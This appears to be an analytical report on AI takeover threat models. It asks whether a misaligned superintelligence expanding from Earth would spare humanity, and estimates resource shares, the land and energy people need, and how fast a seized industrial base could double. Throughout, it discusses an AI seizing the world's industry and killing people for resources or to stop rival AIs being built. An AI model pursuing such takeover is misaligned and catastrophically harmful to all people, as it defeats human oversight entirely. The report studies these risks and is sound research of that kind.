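# Earth as the only industrial base in the first years of an AI's expansion, and what sparing it would cost

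## Why does it matter that an AI would start out on Earth?

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers, and people in general, want. Much of the literature on AI risk considers an extreme case, in which a misaligned AI becomes far more capable than humanity as a whole (a superintelligence), takes control of the world, and builds factories, power plants and computers for its own purposes. Writers disagree about whether people would survive that construction. They disagree partly about the AI's goals, which nobody can inspect in advance, and partly about quantities such as sunlight, land and rates of industrial growth. Arithmetic can settle some of the disagreement about quantities.

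The hopeful argument, the argument from smallness, is that Earth is such a small part of what space offers that an AI would seem to lose almost nothing by sparing it. *Energy from Sun*, a reference page from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, gives the Sun's output as about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts and the amount that reaches Earth as about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI able to gather the Sun's whole output could therefore leave Earth its daylight and give up less than a billionth of that energy.

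Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in 2017 that most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He was predicting that AIs would expand into space, which does not imply that they would leave Earth alone. Others have concluded that they would, a view that Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) attributes to the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

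Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address the argument from smallness in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), on a page titled *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* They accept the figure of one part in 2.2 billion (the percentage they print beside it is a hundred times too large, but the error doesn't affect their argument). One of their answers is that the AI "will start out on Earth", where it could boil away the oceans to cool computers and use the planet's matter to build probes bound for other stars. They write that "Refusing to use up the Earth costs time, and time is important", because galaxies "slip away, forever beyond reach" as the expansion of space carries them out of range of any probe that has not yet left.

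Earth makes up a much larger share of the resources available to an AI at the start than after it has spread through the solar system. Once it has spread, Earth's share of the sunlight available to it is one part in 2.2 billion. At first, though, the AI has no collectors around the Sun and no mines on asteroids, so nearly all the energy, materials and machines it can use are on Earth.

The same point comes up in the debate over whether a misaligned AI would rather bargain with people than fight them. The resources people hold are worth most to the AI at the very beginning, when it wants land and energy for power stations and launch sites, and using resources to grow food or limit pollution slows its growth. The share people need is also no longer tiny. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would cover some 6 million square kilometres.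 That is about 4 percent of the world's land, not counting farms, which now take up about a third. Shares of land and sunlight are different measures, but 4 percent of the land is nearly a hundred million times as large a share as 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sunlight, and almost all of that difference comes from considering the start of the AI's expansion rather than a later stage.

An earlier version of the reply relies on a much weaker resource, the chemical energy in living things. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) cited a figure from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. The extra energy could speed up the AI's thinking or its probes and so win it some galaxies. That may be right, but by Soares's own figure, burning everything alive in a field yields only about as much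 energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it, which is a small gain for an AI that means to cover the field with solar panels. The stronger version of the reply concerns the room, cooling and materials that a fast-growing industry would need, and the damage it would do to the climate as it grew.

An expanding AI might later build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its light. By default, the swarm would leave Earth in darkness. Leaving a gap for sunlight would take some engineering, because collectors closer to the Sun than Earth orbit faster than Earth does, so a hole in the swarm would not stay lined up with the planet by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares add that infrared heat from the collectors would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. They think a superintelligence could probably manage these problems. The figure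 of 4.5 parts in 10 billion includes only the sunlight the AI would give up, not the engineering needed to spare Earth.

### Growth, ceilings and delay

Self-replicating industry consists of factories, robots and power plants that together can build more of themselves without human labour. Its growth would be exponential, at least for a while, meaning that the amount added in each period would be proportional to the amount already there, because twice as many factories build twice as many new ones. The time it takes to double in size is its doubling time. In any one place, land, energy, materials or cooling eventually runs short, and the size at which growth there stops is the ceiling.

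In an invented example, an AI starts with an industrial base of size 1 that doubles every year. After ten years the base reaches 1,024, assumed here to be the largest size Earth can support. In the tenth year alone, the AI builds half of everything it ever builds on Earth. After five years, the base is only 3 percent of its final size.

Restraint here means any limit the AI accepts on its use of Earth so that people survive. If the AI hands half of its starting base to people and grows the rest at the old rate, it begins at 0.5, gets back to 1 after a year, and reaches the ceiling in year eleven. The delay, which is how much later the AI reaches a given size because of restraint, is one year, or one doubling, however long the growth goes on. The loss looks much worse when measured in factories, since at the end of year ten the AI has 512 units where it could have had 1,024. On the same assumptions,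 setting aside 5 percent of the starting base delays the AI by 27 days.

Restraint can also slow the AI's growth or lower its ceiling. If keeping smoke out of the air or reactors away from rivers makes every doubling take 5 percent longer, ten doublings take ten and a half years instead of ten, and the delay would be longer with more doublings. If restraint lowers the ceiling from 1,024 units to 512, the AI loses nothing for nine years and then stops growing on Earth. How much that matters depends on what it has set up elsewhere by then. If its industry is already doubling in space, losing half of Earth's ceiling is a minor loss. If it has nothing in space and its launch programme needs all 1,024 units, it can't expand any further.

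This example partly supports both sides of the dispute. The reply is right that an early sacrifice delays everything the AI does afterwards, out to the last galaxy. But in the simplest case the delay stays fixed rather than compounding, so how much it matters depends on how long it is relative to the whole timetable.

Sparing Earth would delay an AI's expansion only briefly, according to the two people who have pressed the point hardest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Soares's post that the real loss from keeping Earth livable is a delay, probably closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of what they could eventually reach. Neither shows how he reached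 his estimates, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort", so the estimates still need to be tested.

### The size of the cost and the motive to pay it

People who argue about this tend to confuse how much an AI would lose by sparing Earth with whether it would have any motive to accept that loss. Showing that the loss is small does not settle whether the AI would have such a motive.

Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that falls on Earth to a share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Earth receives a fraction of the Sun's light that, applied to Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion, comes to $77.18. Arnault will not send a stranger $77.18 merely because it is a small part of his fortune. Random generosity would not help much either. If he gave $77 to one arbitrary purpose after another, he would run out of money before the three-billionth, and there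 are far more possible purposes than that. The supplement notes that almost nobody keeps forty-one stones in the house, although doing so would take almost no effort.

Christiano also draws on human behaviour but reaches a different conclusion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on the environment, on preventing the deaths of people they mostly do not care about, and on gods the spenders are fairly sure do not exist. The two examples are compatible. Arnault's $77 shows that a low cost is not enough to make someone pay. Christiano's $100 shows that minds with many untidy preferences spend small amounts on many things, and Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be untidy too. Facts about the solar system cannot settle whether an AI would spend resources on human survival, because that depends on the AI's psychology.

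Trade might give an AI a reason to spare people even if it felt no kindness toward them, but comparative advantage, the principle often cited here, supports this less than it seems to. The principle is that two parties can both gain by specialising even when one of them is better at everything. As charlesd353 observes in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, it determines who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone gets paid, which may be too little to buy enough food. An AI that can get more value from using a hectare itself than from the labour of the people living on it has no commercial reason to let them stay.

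Soares's post is explicitly about an AI "truly indifferent to humanity", which would not spare humanity if doing so meant any loss at all. Such an AI could take both the Sun and the biosphere, so it would use the biosphere if the energy in it exceeded the energy needed to collect it. Even a one-second delay would be reason enough to kill everyone, if the AI would gain from the second and lose nothing by the deaths. When Christiano and others objected that an AI might care slightly, Soares answered that the post was not about that case and conceded that indifference needs its own argument. The reply that an AI would start out on Earth is true but unnecessary if the AI is wholly indifferent, and too weak to change anything if it cares a great deal. The reply matters for an AI that would give up something for human survival, though not very much, because its decision depends on how much it would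 have to give up.

Estimates of how likely that middle case is differ widely. Greenblatt put the chance of at least a small motive at perhaps 85 percent, counting compensation from other civilisations as well as the AI's own preferences, while a reader commenting on the same essay put it no higher than 10 to 15 percent. Both are guesses, and there is no obvious way to improve them by calculation. What the AI would lose by sparing Earth depends on how much of its early resources Earth holds, how fast industry can double and how soon it can leave, all of which have at least rough physical limits. That loss is therefore the main subject here, and the report returns to motive only once there is an estimate of the loss to compare it with.

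A loss can be a tiny share of an AI's resources and still be enormous in absolute terms. In the discussion beneath *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe (everything that probes launched now could ever reach) might still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion suns. An AI that weighs preserving Earth against a galaxy may well choose the galaxy, even if it would rather have people than not, other things being equal. Greenblatt replied that the relevant kind of caring is a willingness to give up a certain share of one's resources, however rich one turns out to be, and that people show it often enough, since even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. Whether an AI would count in shares or in galaxies again depends on its motives, so an estimate of the loss from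 delay has to be given in both units before anyone can call it small.

Some reasons for killing people have nothing to do with resources. Soares notes that a humanity which has built one superintelligence could build another, and that removing the builders may be easier than guarding against what they build next. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of mass death after a takeover is conflict between AIs, in which a lead of a few days could decide who gets what. Soares's reason would apply even if Earth were worthless to the AI, but Christiano's is partly about time, because a delay that hardly matters to AIs as a group may make one of them lose the war.

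## What share of an early AI's usable resources is on Earth?

On the first day of its expansion, an AI would have more than 99.99 percent of its usable energy on Earth, along with every mine, smelter and chip factory. The figure in the argument from smallness, one part in 2.2 billion, is far lower because it includes resources that exist but that an AI could not yet use with the machines at hand.

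The same distinction reduces what Earth has to offer. SatNews' *Orbital vs. Terrestrial Solar* (2026) puts the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre. Across the disc that Earth presents to the Sun, that comes to roughly 174,000 terawatts (a terawatt, TW, is a trillion watts). People use about 19 TW from all sources, based on the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), which puts the 2025 supply at over 600 exajoules, 86 percent of it from fossil fuels. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports a higher figure from the International Energy Agency (IEA) of 655 exajoules, or 21 TW.

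Solar panels made 8.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts total electricity use that year at 28,600 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.3 TW. Solar power therefore averaged about 0.3 TW, less than two millionths of the sunlight that reaches the planet. An AI that took over the world today would start with hardly any of the energy available on Earth or in space.

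An AI that took over Earth's industry would gain machines. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. An AI that started with $1 trillion of capital would have to double it almost nine times to reach that size, and taking over the existing stock would let it skip those doublings.

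Most of those machines need people to run them. Forethought expects that even superintelligent AIs would at first direct human workers in existing factories to build robots and other machines. People are therefore among the AI's usable resources, which gives it a reason to keep them alive, but only until robots can do the manual work.

There is very little off Earth for an early AI to take over. The European Space Agency (ESA 2026) puts the mass of everything in Earth orbit, including dead satellites and debris, at a little over 17,500 tonnes, which is about as much steel as the world's mills produce in five minutes. Rockets carried up 3,194 tonnes of payload in 2025, a record year, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, while BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* estimates 2,700 tonnes. SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of the mass each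 year since 2023, according to its prospectus, which Fortune (2026) describes.

Satellites in orbit probably generate about 0.1 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) in total. Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population "rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000"* counts 11,041 working satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. A recent Starlink satellite generates about 10 kilowatts, judging by a comparison in PVTIME's *SpaceX Unveils 170-Metre Space Solar Arrays*. If all of them did, they would produce 0.11 GW. Older Starlinks have smaller panels, but some 5,800 other satellites add a little. The International Space Station contributes only 0.2 megawatts, according to The Next Web.

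| Resource | How much exists | How much machines can use now | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 3.9 × 10²⁶ W | about 0.1 GW, in orbit | UCAR; estimate from Unmanned Airspace and PVTIME |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | about 0.3 TW as solar electricity | worked out from SatNews, Energy Institute and IEA |
| Growth of all plants and algae | roughly 130 TW | the part people harvest | about 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year at 40 megajoules per kilogram |
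| Energy people use, all sources | 19 to 21 TW | all of it | Energy Institute; Bayern Innovativ |
| Electricity (part of the row above) | 3.3 TW | all of it | IEA |
| Human metabolism | 0.8 TW | people's labour | 8.2 billion people at 100 W each |
| Iron in known reserves | 87 billion tonnes | about 1.6 billion tonnes mined a year | US Geological Survey |
| Copper in known reserves | 980 million tonnes | about 23 million tonnes mined a year | US Geological Survey |
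| Factories, power plants and other productive capital | $400 trillion | nearly all, with human workers | Forethought |
| Objects in Earth orbit | 17,500 tonnes | about 15,800 working satellites | ESA |
| Launch capacity | – | 2,700 to 3,194 tonnes in 2025; 2,121 tonnes in part of 2026 | BryceTech; Jonathan's Space Pages |

Satellites generate about 0.003 percent of the electricity people use, and Earth accounts for the other 99.997 percent. Even that small share overstates how much of an AI's growth space could support, because almost all the power in orbit runs radios and cameras, and no satellite can mine, smelt or build another satellite.

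An AI would need data centres first, since it runs on them. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their electricity use grew by 17 percent that year. From about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, that growth brings their average power use to about 55 GW, more than 500 times the power of all satellites combined. The IEA expects their electricity use to double by 2030. Earth has plenty of sunlight and ore, but shortages of machinery such as gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips are already delaying projects.

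### How much of it people need

Optimists in the debate over bargaining have suggested that people might live well even if a settlement left them only 0.01 percent of all resources. The objection is that at the start people would need far more than 0.01 percent of the resources then available.

The inventory supports the objection. One ten-thousandth of 19 TW is 1.9 GW, or a quarter of a watt per person, and a human body runs on about 100 watts. The same share of the world's land would give each person 1.8 square metres, the area of a single bed. The same share of the capital stock would be five dollars per person.

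People now use nearly everything in the usable pool. They farm a third of all land. Each year they also draw some 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water, about a tenth of what the world's rivers carry, and use most of it for farming. They use practically all the energy and raw materials that the economy produces, so until the AI has built its own power stations and mines, anything it takes will leave less for people to consume.

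Keeping people at subsistence would take much less land. Grain fields average about 4 tonnes per hectare, which is enough calories for about 16 people, so 5 million square kilometres, or about 3.5 percent of the land, could feed everyone on grain. Adding beans and oil for a tolerable diet, and allowing for bad harvests, would take more. As a rough check, everyone would fit on 4 percent of the land at the density of Bangladesh. Bangladesh grows most of its own rice, so that area covers much of the food as well as the housing. About 5 percent of the land might be barely enough to keep everyone alive.

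At fifty litres a day each for drinking and washing, eight billion people would use 150 cubic kilometres of water a year, less than half a percent of the flow of rivers, though irrigation would add to that. Energy needs are harder to estimate. If 500 watts per person were enough for cooking, heating, fertiliser and transport, everyone together would need about 4 TW, a fifth of present use. So even at subsistence, eight billion people need hundreds of times 0.01 percent of the land and about 2,000 times 0.01 percent of the energy now used.

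A smaller population could live on 0.01 percent of the usable resources. At the density of Bangladesh, that share of the land has room for 19 million people, and at 500 watts each, that share of the energy would support nearly 4 million. An AI that cared only about the survival of the species could preserve it on that share from the first day, while more than 99.9 percent of the people now alive died. Whether an AI would spare humanity therefore depends a good deal on whether "humanity" means the species or the people now alive.

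The objection also weakens with time, at least for energy. People today use a little more than 17 TW, which is about 0.01 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth. As the AI builds collectors that make more of that sunlight usable, the share of usable energy that people need falls toward 0.01 percent. Their share of the land does not fall, because the AI can't make more land.

### How large the pool on Earth could become

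Land matters most if the AI relies on solar power. It might, because fossil fuels would run out or wreck the climate, and nuclear plants are slow to build. Making solar panels very thin would help them generate the energy used to manufacture them sooner. A plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, rolled out over the ground and held down with steel staples, could last a year. Inside it, two layers of perovskite (a family of light-absorbing crystals, here containing caesium, lead, tin and iodine), each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, would turn light into electricity.

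Nobody makes such film at scale yet, but laboratory cells of this type have reached 28 percent efficiency. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A film that was 25 percent efficient and lost a fifth of its output to dust, heat and wiring would deliver 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, covering the world's 149 million square kilometres of land would yield 6,000 TW, or 6 petawatts (PW), about 300 times the energy people use now.

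That ceiling is generous in that it includes Antarctica and every forest, farm and city, and is calculated as if Siberia were as sunny as Spain. But it leaves out the oceans, where an AI could float solar panels. Waste heat may impose a lower limit, depending on how much warming the AI accepts.

Some materials run short well before land does. The amounts below are in millions of tonnes and cover the whole power system, including iron-based batteries for the night and cables to carry power 1,000 kilometres. The last column shows known reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

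| Material | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 6 PW | Known reserves | Reserves suffice for about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88.4 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
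| Zinc | 2.1 | 125 | 240 | more than 6 PW |

Caesium and iodine run short first, at three or four times present energy use, but neither looks like a real barrier. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, though extracting it takes more energy, and panels could probably use absorbers without caesium. Tin and copper are more serious constraints. Reserves include only the deposits that miners could work profitably today, but an AI with cheap robot labour could mine poorer ore. Counting all known copper deposits raises the limit from 1.1 to 1.7 PW. Aluminium could replace some of the copper, and prospectors may find more of it. These amounts cover only one generation of panels, which last a year, so the AI would have to recycle nearly everything.

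The same distinction applies to ore in the ground as to sunlight. A 100 TW system needs 88 million tonnes of copper, which would take today's mines almost four years to produce, so mining has to grow along with the panels.

If copper did limit solar power to 1.7 PW, the panels would cover about 28 percent of the land. An AI could put them in deserts and leave all existing farms alone. Leaving people the land they need would hardly hold the AI back until it had found a way around the copper limit and wanted the last few petawatts. The fraction of the Earth's surface that people occupy therefore overstates how much they would be in the way in the early phase. At that stage, they would compete with the AI for machines, power and refined metal, which an expanding industry makes more of.

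### Plans for data centres in orbit

Several companies plan to put computers in space, mainly for the sunlight. In November 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, gave SpaceX permission to deploy up to a million Starmind satellites, each designed to operate as a data centre (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). SpaceX must deploy the first by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, or lose the licence. Amazon, which operates a rival satellite business, had called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

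The hardware is further along than those dates suggest. Nvidia has built a compact version of its 72-chip AI system for the satellites, with a launch planned for 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the first satellite could fly in the third quarter of that year, but the company's prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest date. Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 data centre satellites. Google announced a similar project in 2025. A Chinese group has 12 computing satellites in orbit and has run one of Alibaba's language models on them.

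A planned Starmind satellite generates about 100 kilowatts, so a million of them would generate 100 GW. That is a thousand times the power in orbit today and about 3 percent of the electricity people now use. If SpaceX meets its licence in full, Earth's share in 2040 will still be about 97 percent, even if electricity use on the ground doesn't grow. Musk also wants later satellites to approach a megawatt each, according to PVTIME. A million of those would produce 1 TW, nearly a third of today's electricity use.

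Launch capacity is far short of either figure. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) includes a slow scenario in which 1,095 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, carry 4 GW of computing into orbit during 2031. If each flight lifts 150 tonnes, each kilowatt of computing weighs about 40 kilograms. At that weight, the total mass launched worldwide in 2025 would have provided less than 0.1 GW. If a million 100-kilowatt satellites each lasted five years, replacing them would take about 250 times the 2025 launch mass every year.

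The cost of orbital data centres also depends on Starship. Forethought calculates that they would cost the same as ground-based ones if launch prices fell from about $1,500 per kilogram to around $100, and that Starship could reach that price if each vehicle flew about ten times. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ground-based ones. It doubts that they will become competitive, though it thinks they could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years.

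Cooling computers in space is a smaller obstacle than people often assume. A megawatt of heat at 20 degrees Celsius needs about 1,200 square metres of radiator, and The Next Web warns that radiators could outweigh the servers they cool. Forethought says carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, so a megawatt would need only 3 to 6 tonnes, though nobody has flown radiators that good at this scale.

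Forethought expects orbit to hold a negligible share of computing before 2030, but finds it credible that much, perhaps most, of the computing that companies add during the 2030s could go there. Its forecast assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy in the meantime. A superintelligence in control of SpaceX's factories would presumably move faster, and could do much of its thinking in orbit without taking up land that people live on.

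An early AI would still have to make the satellites on Earth, because the factories that produce the chips, panels, radiators and rockets are all there. Nobody can replace a dead chip in orbit, and Forethought allows for a loss of about 9 percent of computing power a year to such failures. At that rate, an orbital fleet cut off from Earth would lose over a third of its computing power in five years and could not build more.

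## How fast could automated industry on Earth grow?

A fully automated industry using today's production methods could double in size roughly every year. Methods chosen for cheap robot labour might cut that to between four and eight months. A power system of very thin, short-lived solar panels could in principle double every few weeks, though the rest of industry probably could not keep up. An AI that gives up half its starting base loses one doubling, which is a much longer delay if doubling takes a year than if it takes a fortnight. The doubling time also determines how long the AI's early phase on Earth lasts.

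### Growth with today's production methods

The supply of workers currently limits industrial growth, since a second steel mill is useless without workers to run it. Damon Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people therefore consume about four-fifths of economic output and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the limit, because factories can make robots. Growth would then depend on how quickly the existing factories, machines and power stations could produce a second set of themselves.

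Binder, a physicist by training, works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he calculates how fast automated industry could grow. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from every other. He takes the buildings and equipment each sector holds, and how fast they wear out, from other official data.

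For example, a hypothetical workshop with $100 of machinery makes $120 of machinery a year. It uses $40 of that for parts and materials and $10 to replace what breaks. The remaining $70 is new machinery, so the workshop grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. The new machines start producing at once, so growth compounds within the year, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about twelve months.

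Binder does this for all 398 sectors together. Let x be the list of what each sector produces, A the materials each sector needs per unit of output, D the equipment it must replace each year, and K the equipment it must hold. If every sector grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The left side of the equation is everything the economy makes, and the right side is how that output is used, as materials, replacements and new equipment. Only one mix of sectors solves the equation with every output above zero. The growth rate g for that mix is the fastest the economy can sustain, a result that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

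Binder treats labour as machinery and prices a humanoid robot body at $30,000. Working nearly around the clock at $30 an hour, the robot does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces more than a hundred workers, on a middling estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, but growth doesn't depend on it much. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and industry still doubles every 18 months.

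The table adds one cost at a time. The census uses "emergency" for plants that run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for normal maintenance. The last column is a theoretical maximum that assumes plants never stop.

| Costs included so far | Emergency: rate per year (doubling time) | No stops: rate per year (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
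| Robots and computers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and fuel extraction needing twice the equipment | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Binder expects a real robot economy to fall between the two columns. A misaligned AI would have little reason to produce consumer goods, so the relevant row for it is the one that stops at lags. That row gives a doubling time of about 1.2 years. The United States is not a special case. With free labour and coarser data, Binder gets growth rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts.

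Binder estimates that mining poorer metal deposits would take only about 0.02 off the annual growth rate, because mining is such a small part of the economy. Fuel is a bigger problem. Building a second copy of the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion remain. Coal would last for many doublings, but burning it would be ruinous for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on solar power with four-hour batteries, at the prices expected for 2030, the growth rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.45 a year. With nuclear power it would be 0.50.

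The doubling time of 1.2 years is somewhat optimistic. It accounts for the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the equipment needed for mining and drilling, which lowers growth much less than Binder's own solar estimate does. That estimate, a growth rate of 0.45 a year, itself leaves out construction lags. If lags slowed a solar economy by the same proportion as in the table, it would grow at about 0.38 a year and double in about 22 months. Binder's later article also puts the doubling time for an economy that does not burn fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

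### The slow first doubling

An AI that took over today's industry could not start at these rates, because the economy produces the wrong mix of goods and services. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery is 17 percent of output and construction is nearly 20 percent, compared with 1 percent and 5 percent in the United States now. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a simpler table of 71 sectors to look for the quickest route from the current mix to the fastest-growing one.

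Machinery and metals output doubles within months, since it is tiny compared with what fast growth needs. Energy output takes longest to double, because power supply is already a large industry and its plants are expensive. With factories running day and night, it doubles in 2.4 years if new plants work as soon as they are paid for, and in about four years with realistic construction times. If half of all output is invested and new plants take six months to start operating, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

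Binder assumes full automation from the first day, which leaves out the time needed to achieve it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots.

Binder keeps American consumption at or above its present level throughout this transition. His four-year estimate therefore already assumes more restraint than a misaligned AI would need to show if it wanted people merely to survive. He finds that scrapping surplus buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, since much of the surplus is housing, which is no use for making steel. But he lets the planner scrap only what people can do without, so it is still unclear how much faster an AI could go by taking everything.

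Binder also considers a simpler case, in which investors build a separate robot economy with a share of national output. If they divert 13 percent of output each year, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert only 0.1 percent, it doubles in about twelve. Investing 130 times less adds only seven years because the robot economy doubles about once a year, and seven doublings make up roughly a factor of 130. Starting small therefore delays expansion much less than growing slowly does.

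### Methods suited to cheap labour

The estimate so far is based on robots doing every job the way American workers did in 2017. Those methods suit an economy with high wages and low interest rates. Binder expects that an automated economy would grow considerably faster if it could change them.

Factories without people need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Leaving these out and building at the fastest speeds achieved so far brings the growth rate to 0.88 a year, even with construction lags included. Better management would add a little by bringing average plants closer to the best.

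Cheaper, less durable machinery could raise the growth rate further. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would end its life in an economy a billion times larger than the one that built it. Almost all of its work would come too late to matter, so it would be better to build something flimsy that works now. It is hard to judge how flimsy machines should be without examining them part by part, so this saving is much less certain than the one on offices. Together with the other savings and a shift toward methods that use more labour and less machinery, it gives a growth rate of about 1.3 to 1.4.

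Old production methods are also useful. Robots and computers could replace a worker at about 8 percent of the present wage. At that price, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five, because the older mill needs less machinery per tonne. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. If each comparable industry uses the cheapest method from five different years between 1947 and 2017, and the economy makes the other savings, the growth rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year. A reasonable range for known methods is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

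### Energy payback time

Growing much faster would take new technology. Energy is the natural place to look for it, because solar power stations limit the growth of an electrified economy most. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. The growth rate of an economy that runs on such panels can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so the economy needs at least 0.69 times ten days, or about a week, to double, however capable its robots are.

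Today's large solar plants take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, mostly because they contain enough material to survive decades outdoors. An AI whose power supply doubled every few weeks could use panels that last only a year. The perovskite film assumed in the 6 petawatt ceiling takes about 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make. At an average output of 40 watts per square metre, it generates that much energy in 28 hours.

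Most of the energy needed to build a solar power system goes into parts other than the photovoltaic film. For a system that carries power 1,000 kilometres and stores some of it for the night, each watt delivered requires 0.15 megajoules to make the panels, 0.57 for the cables, converters and pylons, and 0.17 for iron-air batteries. A watt is a joule per second, so the system delivers the total of 0.90 megajoules in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. If making every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, this would take about three and a half days.

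The factories that make all this also take energy to build. Building an aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules, and producing the metal it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules. The cell therefore has to run for 16 days before producing its metal has used as much energy as building the cell did. Over a normal working life, the energy used to build it would be trivial by comparison. But if the AI's industry doubles every two weeks, most of its smelting cells are only a few weeks old and have made little metal.

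Young factories tie up more energy as the growth rate g rises, so 1/g = T + Cg. T is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days, and C, which measures how much energy the factories tie up, is 154 days². Solving for g gives 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and set up plants lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

A system that uses power where it is generated could double in about ten days, and one that sends power 1,000 kilometres without batteries could double in about 23 days. Even with up to twelve days of transport and waiting added at every step of the supply chain, all of these designs still have doubling times of about ten days to a month.

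These are limits on how fast a power system could copy itself, and a whole economy has to copy much more. Even if energy cost nothing, today's industry, with robots for workers and no offices, would grow at only about 1.5 a year, doubling every five or six months. Everything else would have to speed up about tenfold before the solar limit began to matter. Mines and smelters probably could speed up that much. Robots, vehicles and computer chips are harder to judge, because they depend on long chains of specialised suppliers. An advanced chip now spends around twelve weeks in the factory, and an economy doubling every two weeks would grow 64-fold in that time.

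Like the film, the catalyst in the batteries is unproven. It would have to last a year, but so far it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. A less durable catalyst or a heavier film would lengthen the payback time, though probably not from days to a year.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar starting speed by cruder methods. They expect growth to happen in three stages, the first of which has AIs directing human workers. An AI could watch each worker through a phone camera, give advice and reorganise whole firms. They guess that individuals would become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers might double as office jobs disappeared, for a total gain of about ten times.

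A tenfold rise in output seems too high, because good advice won't make the same furnace produce ten times as much steel. In Binder's figures, running American plants around the clock instead of at their current hours raises growth only from 0.56 to 0.79 a year, which suggests that the machines would reach their limit long before output had risen tenfold.

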